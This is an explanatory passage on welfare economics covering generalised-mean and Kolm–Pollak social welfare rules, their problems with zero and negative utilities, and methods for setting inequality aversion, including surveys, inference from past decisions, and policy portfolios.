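Harsanyi's example counts against giving the worse off absolute priority, but not against giving them some extra weight. An official who keeps strong Pareto and anonymity can give them extra weight without absolute priority only by giving up separability or by using richer information about welfare, such as a fixed zero.

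## The generalised-mean family

An official who can compare both levels and gains may also be able to tell which level of welfare makes a life neither good nor bad for the person living it. She can then set zero at that level, which leaves only her unit arbitrary. With this ratio-scale comparability, the conditions from Maskin's theorem lead to a family of rules, the *generalised means*, with one adjustable number, p, rather than to the sum alone. The derivation assumes for now that every utility is positive.

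### Why the rule adds something up

As in Maskin's proof, continuity, strong Pareto and separability first lead to a sum of functions, one for each person. Blackorby and colleagues derive this sum from Terence Gorman's 1968 theorem, which builds on Debreu's.

To see why, suppose the official uses a fall in Cara's utility from 2 to 1 as a yardstick. She finds the rise in Ann's utility, starting from 1, that exactly makes up for this fall. Perhaps Ann has to go from 1 to 3. The official then finds the next rise that makes up for the same fall, perhaps from 3 to 7, and so on, counting each rise as one step. Because of separability, the steps are the same whatever Ben's utility is, and they still match each other if the official measures them against a fall in Ben's utility instead of Cara's. So she can count how many steps each person has climbed and add up the counts. She can use smaller falls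 as yardsticks to measure the levels in between.

This result requires at least three people. With two, separability adds nothing to strong Pareto, because when only Ann is affected, strong Pareto already ranks the outcomes by her utility. A two-person Gini rule therefore satisfies the axioms, even though no sum of this kind can represent its ranking.

Anonymity lets the official use the same function g for everyone, so she ranks options by

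g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(uₙ).

If g gets flatter as utility rises, a gain counts for less the better off its recipient is. Philosophers call such rules *prioritarian*. Under these rules, unlike the Gini rules, the importance of helping Ann depends only on how well off she is and how much she gains, not on how she compares with others.

### Why the function is a power or a logarithm

So far g can be any continuous, increasing function. The arbitrary unit narrows it down a great deal. Multiplying all utilities by k replaces g(t) with g(kt), and the ranking has to stay the same. Two such sums rank all vectors alike only if one function is a stretched and shifted copy of the other, so for every k there must be numbers a(k) and b(k) such that

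g(kt) = a(k)g(t) + b(k).

Suppose g has a slope everywhere. The slope at t is the weight the official gives to a small gain for someone at level t. Taking slopes on both sides gives k × g′(kt) = a(k) × g′(t), so the ratio of the weights at kt and t depends on k alone. Doubling someone's level therefore changes the weight by the same factor wherever the person started. If a small gain counts half as much at level 2 as at level 1, it must count a quarter as much at 4 and an eighth as much at 8.

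The weight at level t is therefore proportional to tᵖ⁻¹ for some number p. In the example p is 0, because the weight is 1/t. The weight is the slope of g, so integrating it gives g(t) = tᵖ/p, or the logarithm of t when p is 0. When p is negative, tᵖ falls as t rises, and dividing by p makes g increase with t.

The Pigou–Dalton principle limits p to at most 1. It favours taking one unit from Ben and giving it to the worse-off Ann, so the weight must not rise with utility. With p = 2, for instance, the official would add squares and prefer (1, 9), which scores 82, to (5, 5), which scores 50. Whether p can equal 1, which gives the sum, depends on the version of the principle. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018) states a strict version that excludes the sum, because the transfer must increase welfare. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) requires only that the transfer not reduce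 welfare, and the sum meets this requirement because such transfers leave it unchanged.

### The formula and its members

The generalised mean with power p is

Mₚ = ((u₁ᵖ + u₂ᵖ + … + uₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p),

and M₀ is the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of all utilities. Taking the power 1/p at the end does not affect the ranking, but it brings the result back to the original scale. If everyone has 5, the generalised mean is 5 for every p. It is thus the equal level *e* from Roberts's argument, the utility that would be just as good as the actual vector if everybody had it. The axioms above fix only the ranking, so anyone who also wants them to fix this number has to add something, as *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021) does by requiring, among other things, that a society in which everyone has 1 scores 1.

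Economists usually write this family with the parameter γ = 1 − p, so a higher γ means more concern for the worse off. The sum has γ = 0 and the geometric mean has γ = 1. These are the *Atkinson* rules, named after Anthony Atkinson, who used the family in 1970 to measure inequality. Nebel discusses the family at length because it has the support of Matthew Adler, a leading advocate of using social welfare functions in policy. Adler favours it because he accepts the prioritarian conditions and thinks the unit of well-being is arbitrary.

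The table shows the generalised means of the three original options, X = (1, 8, 9), Y = (4, 5, 6) and Z = (3, 7, 7).

| p | Usual name | X | Y | Z | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 6.00 | 5.00 | 5.67 | X |
| 0.5 | | 5.18 | 4.97 | 5.48 | Z |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 4.16 | 4.93 | 5.28 | Z |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.85 | Y |
| −5 | | 1.25 | 4.62 | 3.72 | Y |
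| Limit as p falls to −∞ | Lowest utility | 1.00 | 4.00 | 3.00 | Y |

X wins if p is above about 0.715, Z wins between there and about −0.95, and Y wins below that. X also falls behind Y at about 0.38 and ranks last for all lower values of p. The three rules from the beginning, the sum, the product and maximin, all belong to this one-parameter family. The official's conflicting judgments about X, Y and Z therefore come down to the choice of p, which the axioms do not determine.

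Unlike the rules for full comparability, these rules can treat a gap of 6 between two destitute people as worse than the same gap between two prosperous ones. With the geometric mean, for example, the penalty for the gap shrinks as both people become better off. The geometric mean of (2, 8) is 4, which is 1 below the average, while the geometric mean of (1,002, 1,008) is less than 0.005 below the average.

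### The limit is maximin

As p falls towards −∞, Mₚ approaches the lowest utility, which is the value that maximin uses. However, *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* describes the limit as leximin. The means of (4, 4, 4) and (4, 90, 90) both approach 4, so the two vectors tie in the limit, but leximin prefers the second.

The other description is partly right, because every finite p also ranks the second vector higher, as strong Pareto requires. For any two vectors that are not rearrangements of each other, the ranking agrees with leximin once p is low enough, but how low depends on the vectors. Leximin ranks (1.01, 1.02) above (1, 1,000), and a generalised mean does so only if p is below about −48. If the first vector is (1.001, 1.002) instead, p has to be below about −480. No single p agrees with leximin on every pair, because the generalised means are continuous and leximin is not.

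### If the zero is arbitrary and the unit is not

The same reasoning applies to an official who instead knows the size of a unit of welfare but not where zero lies. Her ranking must stay the same when she adds the same number to everyone's utility. The weight of a small gain then changes by the same factor with each additional unit of the person's utility, rather than with each doubling. At utility u, the weight is proportional to e^(−λu), so she ranks options by the sum of −e^(−λu) over all individuals.

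These are the *Kolm–Pollak* rules, after Serge-Christophe Kolm and Robert Pollak. The Pigou–Dalton principle excludes negative values of λ, which would favour the better off. Blackorby and Bossert note that this family also runs from the sum, as λ approaches 0, to maximin, as λ grows without limit. Among X, Y and Z, the official chooses X if λ is below about 0.07, Z if it is between 0.07 and about 0.42, and Y if it is higher.

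The order of the winners is the same as before, but the two families react differently to changes in the numbers. If λ is 0.05, X is best, and it stays best when 10 is added to every utility. Multiplying every utility by 10 has the same effect as raising λ to 0.5, so Y becomes best. With the geometric mean, which ranks options as the product does, adding 10 changes the choice but multiplying by 10 does not. Only the sum belongs to both families, so it is the only rule left to an official who can fix neither the zero nor the unit of utility. This is another way to arrive at Maskin's theorem.

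Kolm called relative measures of inequality "rightist" and absolute ones "leftist". Nebel retells Kolm's example of the strikes in France in May 1968, which ended with the same percentage rise for everybody. Labourers on 80 pounds a month received 10 pounds more, and executives on 800 received 100 more. Relative inequality had not changed, but the radicals felt cheated because the absolute gap had grown. The example concerns pay rather than welfare, but it illustrates that both invariance conditions have distributive consequences, whatever their justification as rules about measurement.

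Both families also have versions for officials who care about relative position. D'Aspremont and Gevers report that if bystanders may affect a choice only by changing people's places in the order, the resulting rules combine these families with the generalised Gini family. The official transforms each utility by a power, a logarithm or an exponential as before, then multiplies it by a weight for its position, with the heaviest weight on the worst off. *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare* (2026) uses the same kind of argument to rank policies by how fairly they distribute opportunities. Scale invariance and a condition about extra income together fix the form of the utility function. If the planner is averse to unequal opportunity, the only remaining parameter is the degree of that aversion.

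### Utilities at or near zero

So far, we have assumed that utilities are positive. If they can be zero, the formula for the mean is undefined when p ≤ 0, because 0 has no logarithm or reciprocal. We can instead set the mean to 0 whenever anyone has utility 0, as the product does, but then (0, 5, 5) and (0, 90, 90) tie, which violates strong Pareto.

Utilities slightly above zero are legitimate inputs but have an enormous influence. The harmonic mean ranks (0.002, 0.01, 0.01) above (0.001, 1, 1), so the official would take away 99 per cent of two people's welfare to give the third an extra thousandth of a unit. Hammond's axiom led to similar choices, but the harmonic mean was supposed to be moderate, and it is when people's utilities are of roughly the same size. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) acknowledges a different exception,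 at zero itself: power means with p below 1 strictly favour redistribution towards equality "except around 0". If one person has 0, for example, the product is 0 however the others share what they have.

### Utilities below zero

Negative utilities are worse. If zero is the level of a life that is neither good nor bad, then a life of unrelieved suffering is below it. Nebel goes through what the Atkinson rules imply for such lives. Sometimes the formula is undefined, and the official then cannot rank any options as long as one person's life is that bad, even if the choice does not affect that person. Where the formula gives an answer, it is perverse:

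- With p = −2, g(t) is −1/(2t²), which is −0.5 at a utility of −1 and −0.125 at −2. The official would make a miserable person more miserable.
- With p = 1/3, g(t) is three times the cube root of t. For utilities of −8 and −1, the cube roots add up to −3. For −9 and 0, they add up to about −2.08. The official would take a unit from the worse-off person and give it to the better-off one.

One could repair the formula by treating negative utilities separately. Blackorby and Bossert give the general form as g(t) = tᵖ for utilities of zero or more and g(t) = −β|t|ᵖ for negative ones, where p and β are positive. This function is continuous and increasing, and the resulting ranking does not depend on the unit of utility. But if p is below 1, the rule still favours the better off among people below zero, as in the second example, and if p is above 1, it favours the better off among people above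 zero. Blackorby and Donaldson (1982) showed in *Ratio-Scale and Translation-Scale Full Interpersonal Comparability without Domain Restrictions* that aversion to inequality on the whole scale requires p = 1 and a β of at least 1.

With β = 2, for example, the official adds up utilities but counts every unit below zero twice. She favours a transfer from someone at 3 to someone at −1, but she is indifferent between (1, 9) and (5, 5), and between (−9, −1) and (−5, −5). So the rule gives bad lives priority over good ones, but it does not give priority to the worse off within each group, as prioritarians want.

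### A proof with four people

The problem extends beyond powers. Nebel proves that if utilities can be negative as well as positive, no rule can satisfy strong Pareto, anonymity, separability, continuity, the strict Pigou–Dalton principle and invariance to the unit of utility. He credits Campbell Brown with another proof, from 2007.

If four people are all at 0, raising the first to 1 is an improvement, by strong Pareto. Raising the first to 1 and lowering the second to −1 makes things worse, by the Pigou–Dalton principle, because undoing it would be a transfer from the better off to the worse off. By continuity, some loss between 0 and 1 for the second person balances the first person's gain. We can take this loss to be 0.5, since the proof works the same way for any other number.

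| Utilities | Compared with (0, 0, 0, 0) | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.5, 0, 0) | Equally good | The loss balances the gain |
| (2, −1, 0, 0) | Equally good | All utilities have doubled, and 0 doubled is 0 |
| (1, −1, 1, 0) | Better | The first person has given 1 to the third |
| (1, −0.5, 1, −0.5) | Better | The fourth person has given 0.5 to the second |

But the last vector can also be reached another way. A gain of 1 and a loss of 0.5 balance for the first two people, so by separability they balance whatever the other two have. By anonymity, they also balance for the third and fourth people. Making both changes leads from (0, 0, 0, 0) to (1, −0.5, 1, −0.5), so the two vectors must be equally good, which contradicts the earlier conclusion that the second is better.

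We can enlarge a fair exchange by doubling its gains and losses or by repeating it with two other people. Unit invariance makes the doubled exchange neutral, and separability makes the repeated one neutral. This conflicts with giving priority to the worse off, because anyone who does so should prefer the repeated exchange, which spreads the gains and losses more evenly. The argument uses zero utility for everyone as its point of comparison, which doubling leaves unchanged. It doesn't work when all utilities must be positive, because doubling everyone's utility then moves the point of comparison too.

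The remaining rules each violate one of the conditions. Leximin violates continuity. The Gini rules violate separability, and the rule that counts units below zero twice violates the strict Pigou–Dalton principle, since both transfers in the table leave its score unchanged. The Kolm–Pollak rules satisfy all the prioritarian conditions for utilities of either sign but violate unit invariance, which is why Adler rejects them. Nebel would rather give up unit invariance, which he finds less compelling than the ethical axioms.

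An official could also try to avoid negative numbers by using the Atkinson rules only where every life is good. Nebel replies that the official would have to be certain that nobody has, or could come to have, a life below zero, which is impossible in any real society. The official would also need a different rule for all other choices, and could then ask why not use that rule for every choice.

She could instead set zero at the worst possible life. Nebel doubts that there is one, since any life could contain more suffering. If she extends the rule to populations of different sizes by adding up g for everyone who exists, the results are also strange. With p above 0, enough lives barely better than the worst possible one outweigh any given number of excellent lives. With p below 0, every life contributes a negative amount, so enough wonderful lives are worse than any given number of horrible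 ones.

These arguments are strong objections to the family as a general theory for comparing distributions of lifetime well-being. They are much weaker when the quantity cannot fall below zero, as with the units of solar power that a grid accepts from each household. But zero there means that someone receives nothing, which need not be the point at which a life stops being good. The official then has to explain why ratios of that quantity should determine how much priority a household gets.

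### Relative inequality and poverty

Unit invariance also limits what the official may think about poverty, even when all the numbers are positive. In *Can Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Show Compassion for Both Relative Inequality and Poverty*, Sakamoto (2021) gives an example with annual incomes.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor society, first option | $10,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
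| Poor society, second option | $20,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| Rich society, first option | $100,000 | $500,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Rich society, second option | $200,000 | $300,000 | $500,000 |

The incomes in the rich society are ten times those in the poor one, so a rule that doesn't depend on the unit of income must give the same choice in both. Yet in the poor society, person 1 can hardly survive under the first option, so it seems natural to choose the second. In the rich society, everyone lives comfortably under both options, and it would not be strange to choose the first because its total is so much larger.

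If incomes take the place of utilities, a generalised mean chooses the second option in both societies when p is below about −0.56, and the first when p is above it. An official who sets p low enough to rescue the poor person must therefore also give up $1,100,000 of total income in the rich society to move someone from $100,000 to $200,000. The Kolm–Pollak rules can treat the two societies differently, but only by choosing the larger total in the poor society and the more equal distribution in the rich one, which is the wrong way round. They do this when λ is 0.1 for each $10,000, for example.

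Giving up separability does not remove the difficulty. Sakamoto shows that if the versions with weights for people's positions must satisfy the Pigou–Dalton principle for negative values too, the power must again be 1. This leaves a Gini-like weighted sum, possibly with a heavier weight below zero. The sum responds to relative inequality but does not distinguish between a poor society and a rich one with the same proportions.

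The official could make the distinction with a rule that adds up incomes and subtracts $12 for every dollar by which anyone falls short of a $20,000 poverty line. In the poor society, the first option scores $90,000 and the second $100,000. In the rich society nobody falls short, so the scores are simply total incomes, $2,100,000 for the first option and $1,000,000 for the second. The rule satisfies continuity, strong Pareto, anonymity, separability and the weaker version of the Pigou–Dalton principle. It violates unit invariance because of the poverty line. The ranking in the poor society changes if she converts the incomes to yen but leaves the line at 20,000, though not if she converts the line too.

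## Setting the degree of inequality aversion

An official who accepts the axioms for a generalised mean still has to choose p, which determines which of X, Y and Z is chosen. The choice moves from Y to Z at p = −0.95, but hardly anyone has a view on whether p should be above that value, so she needs to translate the number into a judgement she can make.

### The leaky-transfer test

Suppose she can take utility from Ben and give it to Ann, who is worse off, but some of it leaks away in between. The more she cares about the worse off, the bigger the leak she will accept. A generalised mean gives a small gain at level t a weight proportional to tᵖ⁻¹, so if Ann is at level a and Ben at level b, a unit for her is worth

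(b/a)^(1−p)

units taken from Ben.

| p | Ben has 4 times Ann's utility | Ben has 16 times Ann's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0 | 4 | 16 |
| −1 | 16 | 256 |
| −5 | 4,096 | about 16.8 million |

These rates apply to small transfers, because the rate changes as Ann's and Ben's utilities get closer. With p = 0, Ann at 1 and Ben at 8, a very small gain for Ann justifies taking up to about eight times as much from Ben. But a gain of one full unit for her justifies taking at most 4 from him, since (2, 4) has the same product as (1, 8).

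In these terms, the official should choose X if she would take at most about 1.5 units from someone four times as well off to give one unit to the worse-off person. She should choose Y if she would take more than about 15 units, and Z if her limit is in between.

Under a generalised mean, her answer for one ratio determines her answers for all the others. Each entry in the table's last column is the square of the entry to its left, so if she would take 4 units at a ratio of four, she must be willing to take 16 at a ratio of sixteen. If she is not, no generalised mean fits her views, so it is worth asking her about several ratios.

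### Inferring p from past decisions

An organisation that has made such choices for years may have been following some p without stating it. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) works out how many past judgements one needs to recover that p. It assumes that we know everyone's utilities and that the decision-maker uses a generalised mean, possibly with different weights for different people.

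In one version of the task, the decision-maker gives each utility vector a score. The generalised mean of an unequal vector rises with p, so a single exact score would be enough to determine her p. If she gives X a score of 4.16, for example, her p is 0. If her scores are inexact, she must score more vectors, but if the weights are known, the number required does not grow with the number of people affected.

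In the other version, we see only which of two vectors she preferred. If she chose Z over X, her p is below 0.715, and if she chose Z over Y, it is above −0.95. The number of comparisons we need now grows with the logarithm of the number of people, because in a larger group the ranking of two vectors can reverse several times as p changes. If we also have to learn each person's weight, both versions need a number of cases that grows slightly faster than the number of people.

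If the decision-maker picks the wrong option at random in a share ρ of cases, the number of comparisons required is multiplied by 1/(1 − 2ρ)². This factor is 4 when she errs a quarter of the time and 25 when she errs 40 per cent of the time.

Pardeshi and colleagues tested their method with data from an American charity that passes donated food to local organisations. An earlier project had estimated how 18 donors, volunteers, recipients and staff members valued the possible destinations of a donation. This gave the researchers realistic utilities, but they simulated the judgements. They chose values for p and the weights, generated noisy scores or comparisons, and checked whether they could recover those values. With scores and a p of 2.72, the estimates approached the true value as the noise fell and the number of cases grew. With comparisons and a p of −1.62, the estimates varied more,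 possibly because changing p makes less difference when p is negative. The tests support the method for someone whose judgements really do follow a generalised mean, but they are not evidence of what the charity valued.

In practice, the assumption that we know everyone's utilities may be the hardest to meet. Suppose the official gives a small grant to Ann, at utility level 1, instead of Ben, at utility level 4. If Ben would have gained three times as much from it as Ann, the official's p can be at most about 0.21. But if Ann gained three times as much as Ben would have, any p up to about 1.79 would lead to the same choice, including the plain sum and some rules that favour the better off.

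Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, show that this matters in a real case, Mexico's anti-poverty programme PROGRESA. They estimated how much different households gained in consumption, child health and schooling, then found the welfare weights that best explained how the programme had ranked households. Indigenous households were more likely to get help, but they also gained so much more from it that the ranking implies no extra weight on their welfare, and perhaps a lower one. The ranking did imply extra weight for poorer, larger and less educated households, much as Mexican residents favoured in a 2023 survey. These are weights for types of household rather than a value of p, but anyone who infers p from a record of who got what must also separate the weight given to people's welfare from how much they gained.

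Björkegren and colleagues offer their method partly as an audit, which seems the best use for this kind of inference. An organisation can learn what its decisions imply, and people can then object. Pardeshi and colleagues also suggest imitating a successful decision-maker in new cases, but we need a standard other than the record itself to judge who was successful. A fitted p describes past judgements without justifying them. If a charity has neglected some neighbourhoods for years, a rule with weights fitted to its decisions will neglect them more consistently. Pardeshi and colleagues reply to a similar worry that the axioms behind generalised means limit the risk. Those axioms give some protection against erratic rules but little against a bad p, since even their p of 2.72, which favours the better off, satisfies the axioms they cite.

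### Asking people

Another approach is to ask the public directly. Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, gave a representative sample of 2,068 UK adults a test close to the leaky-transfer test, using the standard 0-to-10 life satisfaction scale. The survey set the value of moving someone from 2 to 3 at 100 units, and respondents used a dial to value each higher step. The median answers were 83 for the step from 3 to 4, 69 for the step from 6 to 7, and 50 for the step from 8 to 9.

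The median respondent would give up two units at level 8 for one at level 2. Since 8 is four times 2, this matches a p of 0.5. Fitting all the answers together gives a p of about 0.52, at which the official chooses Z. Layard and Oparina illustrate the effect on policy with two programmes that cost the same. One moves 1,000 people from 2 to 3, and the other moves 1,500 people from 8 to 9. The second raises total life satisfaction more, but with the public's weights the first scores 100,000 and the second 75,000.

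The 0.52 estimate is too uncertain to rely on heavily. A fifth of respondents said the questions made no sense to them at all. Their answers imply a p of 1.10, compared with 0.39 for those who said the questions made complete sense. The dials also stopped at 100, so nobody could rate helping a happier person above the first step. Finally, the calculation treats 0 on the questionnaire as zero welfare. If the scale ran from 1 to 11 instead, the same answers would give an estimate of p roughly 0.1 lower.

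The method of asking matters even more. Layard and Oparina compare their result with a 2026 study by Cooper and colleagues, who offered 300 British adults gambles between levels of life satisfaction. If moving someone from 2 to 4 is worth 100, the gambles imply that moving someone from 8 to 10 is worth between 2 and 13, depending on how one combines people's answers. Layard and Oparina's respondents put it above 50. The gambles correspond to a p between about −0.8 and −2.3, and at the lower end of that range the official should choose Y instead of Z. The gambles may also reflect people's dislike of risk. The method also matters in studies of income. Questions about transfers from richer to poorer people imply a p between 0.5 and 0.9, while questions about which of two societies is better imply a p from 0 down to below −2.

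Answers also vary with how respondents rate their own lives. People who rated their lives at 10 had a p of 0.86, whereas those at 7 or below had values between 0.43 and 0.52. The difference could come from self-interest or from a failure to imagine being unhappy. Either would be a reason to ask people before they know what their own position will be.

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies in which 2,508 participants chose a principle for an AI assistant. Each participant harvested trees in a group of four, where the other players were bots presented as people, and expected a bonus for a larger harvest. The players' fields differed in density. The assistant could either help the worst-off players or maximize the group's total harvest by helping those with the densest fields. Some participants chose before they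 knew which field they had, as if behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, and others chose afterwards.

In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the worst off were 9.3 times as high behind the veil. In two larger studies with about 890 people each, they were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high. The effect persisted in a fourth study, in which participants knew that the others were bots. It was not statistically significant in the fifth, which replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B". That study had only 235 participants, so it could have missed a moderate effect, but the result suggests that the effect in the earlier studies was partly due to the wording.

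Weidinger and colleagues then gave participants a new field and asked them to choose again. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the worst off now stood to lose by it. Among them, 66 per cent of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept to their choice, compared with 30 per cent of the others. Most people who had chosen the largest harvest and now stood to lose abandoned that choice, whether or not they had first made it behind the veil.

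Most people behind the veil of ignorance chose to help the worst off, as Rawls predicted and Harsanyi did not. Their attitudes to risk were a poor predictor of this choice. Whether they mentioned fairness when explaining the choice was a good predictor, but they may have mentioned it because they had just chosen the option that sounds fair.

The main limitation for an official who wants a value of p is that participants could choose between only two principles. A preference for helping the worst off puts only an upper limit on a person's p, so it could reflect either moderate priority for the worst off or maximin. The limit depends on how much more the assistant could harvest in the dense fields. Weidinger and colleagues suggest offering more principles, such as guaranteeing everyone a minimum and maximizing the harvest beyond that.

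They also acknowledge that evidence of this kind "cannot conclusively settle the question" of which principles are right. At best, a survey justifies a value of p to people who think that policy should follow public opinion. Even those people would have to choose between the answers about transfers, the answers about gambles, and the choices people make behind a veil.

### Letting aversion vary with circumstances

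These methods are all used to find one degree of inequality aversion that applies everywhere, but hospitals seem to change theirs with the circumstances. They normally give priority to the sickest patients, while in a disaster many switch to those most likely to survive. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, propose rules that allow such a switch.

Their main axiom, *increasing inequality aversion*, applies when an official prefers an unequal utility vector to one in which everyone has the same utility. She must still prefer it if all the utilities in both vectors shrink by the same proportion, so she may become more tolerant of inequality as everyone gets worse off, but never less. *Decreasing inequality aversion* requires her to keep the preference when all the utilities grow by the same proportion. Generalised means satisfy both axioms because proportional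 changes to all the utilities don't affect their rankings.

The resulting rule extends the full-comparability rule that judges an option by its lowest weighted average of utilities across a set of weightings. In the extended rule, the set depends on how well off society is. As welfare rises, the set can expand from equal weights alone, which rank options by the sum of utilities, to every possible weighting, which gives maximin.

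This seems circular, since she needs the set to measure welfare and needs to know welfare to pick the set. A crude threshold does lead to contradictions. Suppose two patients have survival chances of 0.1 and 0.5, and a single ventilator would double the chance of whoever gets it. The official declares a crisis if average welfare is below 0.4. She maximizes the sum of the chances in a crisis and uses maximin otherwise. In a crisis she treats the stronger patient, but the average is then 0.55, so there is no crisis. In normal times she treats the weaker patient, which raises the lowest chance to 0.2, but the average is then 0.35, so there is a crisis.

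Echenique and colleagues therefore require the welfare level that picks the weights to equal the level those weights produce. In their ventilator example, welfare v satisfies

v = (1 − v) × mean + v × lowest,

so the lowest chance of survival counts for more as v rises. Solving for v gives mean/(1 + mean − lowest). Treating the stronger patient scores about 0.38 and treating the weaker one about 0.30, so the stronger patient gets the ventilator.

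They prove that increasing inequality aversion leads to exactly this kind of rule, though not to this particular formula, when combined with continuity, a weak Pareto condition, convexity and *mixing invariance*. Mixing invariance means that if an unequal vector is as good as everyone having c, then so is any weighted average of the two.

With many patients, the rule switches priority from the weak to the strong when ventilators become scarce enough. Suppose 17 per cent of patients are weak and the survival chances are as before. The rule treats the weak first if there are ventilators for half of all patients, but the strong first if there are ventilators for only a fifth. No generalised mean can switch in this way, because when treatment doubles everyone's chances, a p below 0 always favours the weak, a p above 0 always favours the strong, and a p of 0 makes the official indifferent.

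The example is less persuasive when there are too few ventilators to treat all the weak patients. At least one of them then goes untreated under every policy, so the lowest chance is always 0.1 and the mean decides. The rule favours the strong here because it gives extra weight only to the lowest chance, which rescuing most of the weak does not raise. This result does not depend on how aversion varies, since a fixed mixture of the mean and the lowest chance would give the same answer.

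Echenique and colleagues also characterise rules with decreasing inequality aversion. They cite governments that protected poor pupils in hard times, such as Indonesia, which directed scholarships to its poorest students during the 1997 financial crisis. One such rule uses maximin until the worst-off person reaches a threshold, and the sum of utilities from then on. With a threshold of $20,000, this rule would make the choices that seemed natural in Sakamoto's example, selecting the more equal distribution in the poor society and the larger total in the rich one.

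The theorems do not determine whether the official's aversion should rise or fall with welfare. Even if she knows the direction, she must decide how fast her aversion changes. This requires choosing a whole function, whereas a generalised mean requires only one number. So these rules suit someone who already has firm views about particular emergencies and wants to apply them consistently.

### Offering a few solutions

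If people cannot agree on p, it may help to check how much the disagreement matters. In the original example, Y's generalised mean is at least 83 per cent of the best available for every p up to 1. The better of Y and Z reaches at least 94 per cent over the same range. The official could drop X and ask people to choose between Y and Z without mentioning p.

Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) do this for reinforcement learning in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*. In reinforcement learning, a computer learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Here each group of people has its own reward, and a *policy* is a rule for how to act in every situation. They look for a *portfolio*, a small set of policies that contains, for every p up to 1, one whose generalised mean is at least, say, 90 per cent of the best achievable.

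The search relies on the fact that a generalised mean never falls as p rises. It starts with p low enough that the rule is practically maximin (about −24 for twelve groups and a target of 90 per cent) and finds the best policy for that p. If the policy's score at that p is at least 90 per cent of the best score achievable at some higher p, the policy meets the target for every value in between. The algorithm moves up as far as this check allows, finds the best policy at the new p, and repeats until p reaches 1. The number of policies needed depends on the target and on the ratio of the largest reward to the smallest, but not on the number of groups.

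Kim and colleagues tried the method on a simulated taxi service, simulated disaster aid, and a programme run by the Indian charity ARMMAN, whose health workers telephone a limited number of mothers each week. They never needed more than ten policies. In the ARMMAN case, one policy reached 92.4 per cent of the best score for every p they checked, and two reached 98.2 per cent. Two policies picked at random reached about 55 per cent. In the taxi case, a portfolio with a target of 90 per cent reached 87 per cent, probably because the learning algorithm did not always find the best policy.

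*Provably Small Portfolios for Multiobjective Optimization with Application to Subsidized Facility Location* (2025) develops the same idea for costs, with objectives that range from the total cost to the largest single cost. It notes that most earlier models either fix a fairness criterion or do not discuss how to choose one.

A portfolio can show that the choice of p makes little difference to the score, but it does not justify any value of p, and individuals' utilities can still change considerably. An official who adds utilities loses less than 6 per cent of the average if she accepts Z instead of X, yet person 3 drops from 9 to 7 and person 1 rises from 1 to 3. Kim and colleagues therefore also chart how three policies for ARMMAN would affect women of different ages and levels of education, so that staff can compare them. These charts are more informative than a value of p, but they also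 allow staff to pick a policy because it helps a group they favour, which anonymity was supposed to prevent.

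## Whether the invariance conditions follow from how welfare is measured

An official whose ranking depends on the unit of welfare seems to be making an elementary mistake. Nebel compares her to someone who is willing to run a distance given in miles but not the same distance given in kilometres. He imagines two units of welfare, the util and the shmutil, with a fixed conversion rate between them. If the official's choice between X, Y and Z depended on which unit she used, she would have to find out which unit is correct, but neither is. On this standard defence, the invariance conditions only keep arbitrary features of the numbers out of the ranking and make no moral claim.

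The theorems depend heavily on this defence. If it fails, Maskin's other axioms let the official add up any continuous, increasing function of people's utilities, and she must choose which one.

### More welfare or a smaller unit

In 1977 Sen noticed a problem with the defence. If all the utility numbers double, everyone may have become twice as well off, or the official may have halved her unit. The invariance conditions require the ranking to stay the same in both cases. This is reasonable for a change of unit, but much less obviously so for a general rise in welfare.

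Nebel illustrates this with an official who gives priority to the worse off only below a sufficient level of welfare, here 50. One rule of this kind adds up everyone's utilities and then subtracts the amount by which each person falls below 50.

| Situation | Threshold | Equal option | Unequal option | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | (45, 45) scores 90 − 10 = 80 | (60, 30) scores 90 − 20 = 70 | Equal |
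| Everyone is twice as well off | 50 | (90, 90) scores 180 | (120, 60) scores 180 | Neither |
| Original, in units half the size | 100 | (90, 90) scores 180 − 20 = 160 | (120, 60) scores 180 − 40 = 140 | Equal |

Unit invariance forbids the change of verdict between the first two rows. But the official has a good reason for the change, since nobody is below the threshold any more. When she only switches to smaller units and converts the threshold to match, she reaches her original verdict again, so she isn't confused about units.

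The condition also excludes some views about population. Suppose the official thinks that adding a person makes things worse if that person's welfare would be below some positive level, say 5, and better if it would be above. If Ann has 10, adding Ben at 1 makes things worse, but if both would be ten times as well off, adding Ben makes things better because he would have 10. Nebel argues that people can reasonably hold views like this one and the sufficiency threshold, and that refuting them takes a moral argument, though he endorses neither.

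### Putting the scale into the input

Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, attribute the problem to missing information. A utility profile records that Ann has 40 under some option, but not what 40 means. They therefore define a *scale-dependent social welfare functional*, which ranks the options for each combination of utilities and scales. A scale consists of the possible values and an interpretation of them, like a university's grades and its standards for awarding them.

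In their main example, a rule adds up utilities if everyone reaches a minimum level under both options, and uses maximin otherwise. The minimum is 25, and the options are (40, 70) and (50, 50). The first option wins because its sum is larger, 110 to 100. Then everyone's welfare falls by half, to (20, 35) and (25, 25). One person is now below the minimum under the first option, so maximin applies and the second option wins. The official then halves the unit in which she measures welfare. The numbers return to (40, 70) and (50, 50), but the minimum becomes 50, so maximin still applies and the second option still wins.

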